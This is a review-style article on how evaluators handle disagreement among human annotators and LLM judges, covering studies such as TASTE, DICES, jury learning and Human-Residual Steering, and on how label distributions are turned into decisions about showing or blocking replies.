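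Passing the test means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That would exclude the four medical replies, which had an alpha of about 0.18.

In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's label raised agreement. Higher agreement is welcome if people are making random errors about a right answer, but not if the evaluator wants to know how they differ. On reply B, two random annotators agree 47% of the time, while a model that always says "refuses" agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time. Adding that model's labels would raise agreement by hiding some of the disagreement. Omar and colleagues say their test concerns the judgement annotators share, and offer a stricter version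 in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

Omar and colleagues also suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators. On DICES, the conversation-safety dataset, four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators. Of these, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Neither the pooled nor the per-group test compares a model's distribution with people's, which they leave for future work.

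### Do models and people disagree about the same items?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that recent models label texts in a way that is indistinguishable from attentive people. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts independently, using the same instructions.

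| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model, except Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Two random picks from the models differ, all three people agree | 7.5% | 8.5% |
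| Two random picks from the models differ, people are split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they disagreed more about the texts that divided people. On a smaller set of texts, the models agreed with the researchers better than 165 crowd workers did. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer instructions, which raised agreement among themselves, measured by alpha, from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small older ones got worse.

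These results are a good reason not to count every difference between a model and a person as the model's mistake, but they don't show that models could replace a sample of people. The three people were doctoral students in the same field, and they had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team might have agreed more. GPT-5.5 helped to write the instructions and was also one of the models tested. Everyone was also told to apply a definition, so the study provides little evidence about whether models can reproduce personal judgements.

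The models' disagreement also doesn't measure how divided people are. On texts where the three people had split two to one, the chance that two models' picks differed averaged 25%, about what an 11-to-2 split among 13 models would give. Similarly, the 32 judges' vote shares were often far from people's. An evaluator can still use disagreement between models to choose which items to send to many annotators.

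When some items remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, calculated by counting all the ambiguous items first as "no" and then as "yes". If reply A is clearly a refusal and the other three are ambiguous, the refusal rate is between 25% and 100%. A range that wide isn't very useful, but reporting only the 75% from a majority vote would hide how uncertain the rate is.

### Which definition does the model apply?

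A model learns a meaning for words like "toxic" and "refusal" in training, and that meaning may differ from the evaluator's definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to define toxicity and related terms, then measured how similar the answers were to the definitions used by six datasets. The closer a model's definition was to a dataset's, the more accurately it labelled that dataset's texts, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets. Memorisation of the texts didn't explain the link.

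Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the concept's name. High-confidence errors were especially hard to correct. But "error" here means any disagreement with the dataset's label, and some labels are probably mistaken or disputable.

The researchers also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their summary for general readers, explains that "you are awful at this" could be toxic in an online game without being hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The models did respond to the definitions, labeling fewer texts as toxic under narrow ones and more under broad ones, but their stated confidence stayed about the same. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's confidence to detect that the model is applying the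 wrong definition.

The models in this study, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are well behind current ones, which may follow definitions better. An evaluator can test this by having a model label reply D twice, once by what the reply delivers and once by its stated position. A model that gives the same label both times has failed to follow at least one of the definitions.

Following a definition is no help in descriptive annotation, and asking one model ten times doesn't reproduce ten people's different ideas of a refusal.

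### Moving a judge's ratings towards people's

If a model's distribution doesn't match people's, developers can try to correct it. The simplest method is to learn from human labels how to adjust the probabilities that the model outputs. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, make the adjustment inside the model instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Their method changes those numbers at one layer:

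1. The model reads the item as usual, and the method records the numbers at the chosen layer and the model's initial ratings.
2. A small added component uses both to calculate a correction for this item.
3. The method adds the correction to the numbers, and the remaining layers turn the result into a new distribution of ratings.

The developers train the added component on individual people's ratings and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the Jensen–Shannon distance from people's ratings, so lower is better.

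| | Average of 14 tests | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Best method that adjusts only the output | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 |

Steering was best on 13 of the 14 tests, but adjusting the output achieved nearly 90% of the average improvement. Retraining the model on people's ratings did slightly better than steering, averaging 0.338, but changed about 88 times as many parameters.

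Steering still requires human labels, because the added component has to learn from people's ratings for each kind of judgement. Lyu and colleagues report that what it learned on one test transferred poorly to others, and that it made some good predictions worse. Steering also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies don't usually give to outsiders. It may be most useful for getting more information from a limited number of human labels. When people labelled 10% of the items in two datasets, combining their labels with the steered model's ratings was as informative as 38–39% more human labels. The unsteered model's ratings helped little or made the estimates worse.

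### TASTE and expert disagreement about safety research

AI developers would like models to help choose which safety research to pursue, but experts often disagree on the choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of how well models predict experts' preferences between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

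The gold label for each pair of proposals is one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well people would do, they used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label. They drew one such score at random for each proposal and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check. The two scores could come from different people, because often no other researcher had rated both proposals. When the same person had rated both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

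The 77% is therefore how often experts agree on pairs that one of them felt strongly about, not how accurately they identify good research. Before the discussions and the selection, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A model could also score higher than 77%. If each researcher independently matches a shared consensus equally often, each must match it about 87% of the time for two of them to agree 77% of the time. A model that always gave the consensus would then score about 87%.

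The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank most of the models. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched only about four of the 18 labels for proposals that answered the same question, far fewer than guessing would. As an explanation, Baig and colleagues suggest that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to.

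In the recorded discussions, the experts disagreed for several reasons. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality. Discussion can correct a misreading but can't show whose expectations are right. Since the data include the researchers' separate scores, evaluators could also test whether models predict which proposals divide experts.

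Evaluators can create a right answer for some questions about research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment proposals reconstructed from published papers with copies that had a deliberate flaw in the method, and models had to pick the sounder version. Human checkers judged 86% of a sample of the pairs valid. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, scored 77.9%. Recognising a flawed experiment is a different skill from predicting which of two proposals a researcher would prefer, so neither score can replace the other.

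## Choosing whose labels count and making decisions from them

A label distribution describes a particular group of people. Suppose the five annotators who called reply D a refusal were all clinicians and the five who called it an answer were all patients. If all ten count equally, each label gets 0.5. If 80% of the chatbot's users are patients and the evaluator weights the two groups to match, the same labels give 0.8 for "answers" and 0.2 for "refuses".

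The evaluator could also weight users by how many replies they read. If each clinician reads five times as many replies as each patient, patients read only 80 of every 180 replies, and this weighting gives "answers" 0.44. The evaluator could instead count only the patients, because a missing dose would hurt them most, or only the clinicians, because they can tell whether the dose is complete. The evaluator can calculate the result of each option, but must make a value judgement to choose the group, its weights, and the cutoff, which is the share of people who must object to a reply before the developer acts.

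Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 80% of the weight on patients, ten annotators give about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones. The weighted figure of 0.8 depends on only five patients. Even if all five say "answers", the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all patients who would say so extends down to 48%. If 48% of patients and no clinicians said "answers", the weighted figure would be 0.38.

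### The DICES dataset

Few datasets have enough labels per item to show how groups differ, but *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that does. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Some are mild, such as one in which someone says they are fine and the chatbot responds that they don't have to talk to it. *SimBench* (2025) reuses this example to test whether language models can simulate people's answers.

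Between 60 and 70 raters in India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations. A separate pool of 123 people in the United States each judged all of the other 350, so differences between groups can't come from the groups having seen different material. The researchers wanted equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial and ethnic groups. After they removed 19 people for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, 104 remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Of these, 49 belonged to Generation Z.

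These raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of them. By this rule, 33% of the 36,400 ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure". A rating counts as "unsafe" whether the rater thought that the chatbot had incited hatred or only that it had promoted a brand. The dataset includes the answers to all 16 questions, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

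Trust and safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. The specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The specialists write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy while the raters gave their own impressions. The gap also depends on how many raters must say "unsafe" for a conversation to count as unsafe. If fewer than half were enough, the raters' combined label would match the specialists' on some of the 30%, but more of the conversations that the specialists called safe would count as unsafe.

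Whether a conversation is judged unsafe can depend on whose labels count. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. In a population of just these two groups, a majority would call it unsafe only if more than about 42% were Black. These shares come from 23 Black and 25 White raters, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point gap runs from roughly 7 to 60 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical.

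Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to the ratings, but some combinations did. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. Age also had a clear effect, but the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other about the direction of that effect.

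### How much groups explain

Homan and colleagues also found that a statistical model using only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%, so a rater's demographic group adds very little once a model accounts for how that person tends to rate.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn to predict people's labels from their age, gender, race and education. They trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. When the test annotators had also appeared in training, demographic information helped a little, and a code identifying each annotator helped much more. For new annotators, demographic information made practically no difference.

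The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. Their demographic profiles worked like annotator IDs, so the model was probably recognising individuals. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the study can't measure how much judgements differ between countries.

Other studies also find small effects overall. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that personal characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in labels on many language tasks. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets on harmful language. In the two they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own. In one of these, though, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects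 towards zero, so it could have missed some weak ones.

The link between annotators' backgrounds and their labels varies with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in DICES but a strong one, especially for age, in ratings of conversations between doctors and patients. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found mostly small associations when people labelled election posts. The strongest was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and Jurgens conclude that group identity matters most on socially charged tasks and doesn't consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

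Group membership can matter a great deal for decisions even when it explains only a small share of the variation in labels. Suppose clinicians and patients agree completely on 95 replies out of 100, about half of them refusals, and split along group lines on the other five. Group membership explains only about 5% of the variation in labels, but it explains all the disagreement. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar contrast in labels for sexist tweets. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.

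An evaluator should therefore check whether groups differ on the contested items, without assuming that one member can represent a group. Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to recruit. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that people's use of social media, and whether they consider toxic content a problem, help greatly in predicting how they label hate speech. The annotators recruited for *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a dataset about the "cancelling" of celebrities, were 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers with an interest in the subject. Such a group may understand the issue better than a random sample, but the share of its members who choose each label doesn't show how the public would label the items.

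### Jury learning

An evaluator who takes a majority vote has already chosen a group, often just the people who signed up for the work. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a classifier whose operator has to choose openly. They demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It works in five steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to, much as a streaming service predicts which films a viewer will like.
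2. The operator fills 12 jury seats by describing who should sit in them, for example six women and six men. The seats can depend on the comment, with more women on the jury when a comment is about women.
3. The system randomly picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median result. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.
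5. It can search for the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the decision.

For the last step, let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group *k* has now, $p_k^*$ the number it would have after the change, and $s_k$ its predicted rating. To find the smallest change that makes a comment count as toxic, the system solves

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

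The cutoff of 1 corresponds to "slightly toxic". On reply D, a jury of eight clinicians and four patients would vote "refuses" by eight to four. An operator can then see that "answers" would win a majority only if at least three clinicians were replaced with patients.

Jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81. Group information therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues. The standard classifier was also much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings than Asian annotators' (average errors of 1.12 and 0.83), while jury learning was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

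Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 responses that they could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the original dataset. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about more than usual. But the standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some of those reversals may have come from the difference between the models rather than from who was on the jury. Running jury learning with juries that matched the original dataset's proportions would have separated the two causes.

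The system predicts how the jurors would vote on the comment without showing it to them, so a wrong prediction attributes to a juror an opinion they don't hold. Gordon and colleagues also warn that an operator could fill a jury with racists, or that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test other compositions.

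Later researchers have mostly worked on the prediction step. For example, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) represents annotators as points in a mathematical space, based on their full combination of traits, and moves annotators further apart when they disagree. "Jury" has also come to mean something different in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), where it is a panel of nine small language models. Researchers score the models' answers against a single gold answer, so nobody has to decide which people to represent.

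### Showing or blocking a reply

A product must either show a reply or block it, so somebody has to reduce the distribution of labels to one decision. A developer who keeps the distribution can choose the rule for making that decision separately, explain it, and change it later without collecting new labels.

The simplest rule is a cutoff. Suppose a share *p* of people consider a reply unsafe. Showing it does harm *h* to each of them, and blocking it costs each of the others *b*. Blocking does less total harm when $hp > b(1-p)$, which means

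$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If showing an unsafe reply is four times as bad as blocking a useful one, the developer should block a reply when more than 20% of people object to it. A majority vote makes sense only if the two harms are equal. For some questions, the developer should ask people whether a reply is acceptable, since they may tolerate one they wouldn't have chosen. This rule also assumes that people's objections track real harm, which is doubtful for questions such as the right drug dose, where most people can be wrong.

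A cutoff is cheap to apply, but small differences in the rule can reverse the decision. The "lynching tree" conversation gives these results:

| Rule | Share who call it unsafe | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 104 raters count equally, block above 50% | 59% | Block |
| All 104 raters count equally, block above 60% | 59% | Show |
| 80% White and 20% Black, block above 50% | 43% | Show |
| Choose the action that the fewest people oppose in the group that opposes it most | 36% of White raters, 70% of Black raters | Block |

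Under the last rule, blocking the reply is slightly better, because showing it goes against the 70% of Black raters who called it unsafe, while blocking it goes against the 64% of White raters who didn't. This rule protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can let a very small group determine the outcome for everyone, and the share of that group who object is hard to estimate from a few raters.

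Developers can also send close cases to a human reviewer. If 1,000 replies a day fall between 40% and 60%, and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes about 33 hours a day, and users have to wait. The reviewer's own reading then decides the case, so the developer still needs to give the reviewer a rule to apply. With ten labels per reply, a share near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so many replies would go to review by mistake. Developers could also choose what to review by topic. Maurer and colleagues suggest flagging certain topics, because an automatic filter shouldn't react to every text that mentions Muslims or Jews.

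Separate settings for different users would let clinicians and patients each get replies that suit them. But the developer would need to know who each user is, so users would give up some privacy, and would have to test every version. Separate settings also don't work for a public comment that everyone sees. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one value question with another, since the developer must decide when it is appropriate. It is helpful to adjust a scientific explanation to a student's level, but not to change the facts to fit a user's false beliefs.

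A chatbot can sometimes avoid the choice by writing a different reply. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if one person wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, a short reply that doesn't discriminate satisfies both. A developer could similarly remove the opening refusal from D and state the dose plainly, but would then need new labels from both groups. The change won't help if the groups disagree about whether a chatbot should give doses at all.

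An evaluator who only has to report a result can give a range. The table shows the refusal rate for the four medical replies under different rules, assuming that clinicians and patients differ only on D.

| Share of people needed for a reply to count as a refusal | Equal weights | 80% patients |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 25% | 25% |

The rate again ranges from 25% to 100%, but even a wide range can help compare systems. If one system refuses less often than another under every rule, the evaluator can compare them without deciding which rule is right. The evaluator should choose the rules before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could report only the rules that make its system look good.

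### Preserving disagreement or reducing it

Fleisig and colleagues think that research on annotator disagreement has left the main questions about values unanswered. Researchers seldom say whether a task has a correct answer, whose views should determine it, or whether those views should count equally. They also rarely say which disagreements are acceptable. A painting of a bird could reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and they are hard to challenge when researchers don't state them.

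They propose choosing a point between "democratic" and "expert-driven" labelling for each task. A task that requires medical knowledge needs people with medical training, while everyone in a community should have a say in its norms. They also count lived experience as a form of expertise. This is a good way to describe the choice of labellers for reply D, but it doesn't settle whose labels should count, because clinicians know more about doses and patients know more about what patients understand.

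Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that developers should preserve variation in preference data as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*). Preference data records which replies people prefer, and developers use it to train chatbots. They cite research that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, with pure error causing fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most large public datasets nevertheless have one annotator per example or keep only a merged label.

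They advise recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, releasing individual labels, and collecting ratings and descriptions as well as comparisons. They also suggest measuring how much worse a model serves a minority than a model trained to suit that minority would. When only one decision is possible, they recommend following courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions.

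Most of their arguments are about useful consequences, such as models that represent more people and datasets that outsiders can examine. These are good reasons to keep the labels even if one sees no value in variation itself. The stronger claim, that variation is valuable in itself, doesn't help a developer decide what to do about reply D, and in the comparison with courts, a majority still decides the ruling. Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge that preserving variation takes more money and computing power.

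Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, put more emphasis on removing avoidable disagreement. They recommend clear instructions, training, short tasks and pilot studies. If a task is objective, such as counting how often a name appears, the evaluator should resolve any remaining disagreement. If the task depends on people's beliefs and experiences, the evaluator should measure disagreement in a sample of the product's users and use the result to make a decision.

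They also warn against guidelines that define too much. In one study of television violence, researchers achieved high agreement with detailed rules that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, applied this approach to two filters that could stop controversial questions from reaching a workplace chatbot. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter flagged 988 that the other let through, and the other flagged only 23 that the stricter one let through. They chose 50 of the 988 and recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users to judge whether a good response to each question would have to be subjective or based on values. Eighty people passed an attention check and judged ten questions each, which gave about 16 judgments per question. For most questions, the judgments leaned towards "yes",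 so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

The labels support this decision less well than they appear to. Participants judged whether a question called for a subjective response, but the researchers decided that such questions should be blocked. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), and a smaller cluster of questions leaned towards "no". The researchers also averaged the answers on a scale where "maybe" lies halfway between "yes" and "no", so a question that split people evenly between "yes" and "no" got the same score as one that everyone answered "maybe". On this test set, the stricter filter raised the share of blocked questions from 1.1% to 13.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much users mind losing those answers, which the study didn't measure.

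All three papers aim to remove mistakes and recruit the right people, but they differ mainly on what to keep after a decision. Kraus and Kroll only needed to choose between two filters, while Xu, Santosh and Plank also want to keep a record of the dissent. Keeping that record takes little work once the labels exist, and the next developer may need to use them to make a different decision.

### What to publish

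Many datasets lack the information that another evaluator would need to apply a different rule. In a survey of hate speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 78, more than half, reported nothing about annotators' demographics, and only three reported political leanings. The datasets' creators also merged labels in different ways. They used a simple majority in 48 datasets, brought in extra annotators in 27, and discarded items that annotators disagreed about in nine.

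Fleisig and colleagues recommend documenting how the researchers selected and filtered annotators, how many items each person labelled, and what limits the researchers set on acceptable answers. For an evaluation that leads to a decision, a full report would include:

- the exact question, instructions and answer options, and whether annotators were applying a rule or giving their own judgement;
- the population that the annotators represent, how the evaluator recruited them, and how many came from each relevant group;
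- every individual label with a code for the annotator, including labels that the evaluator excluded and the reason for each exclusion;
- the weights, the cutoff and the treatment of ties, with the name of whoever chose them and their reasons;
- the results under several other weights and cutoffs.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a standard, machine-readable field for annotator demographics and uses DICES as an example.

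Publishing all of this can expose annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model can recognise someone by their combination of age, gender, race and education, so a colleague or neighbour may be able to as well. To reduce this risk, Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters into a larger category. An evaluator can publish broad categories or release only the counts for each group on each item. In either case, they can give the full data to researchers who agree to protect it. Broader categories protect annotators better but hide differences within each category.

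Counts by group are enough for many purposes. If the report on reply D shows counts of 5/0/0 for clinicians and 0/0/5 for patients, a reader can apply any group weights and any cutoff. The reader can't weight the groups if the report gives only the combined counts of 5/0/5.
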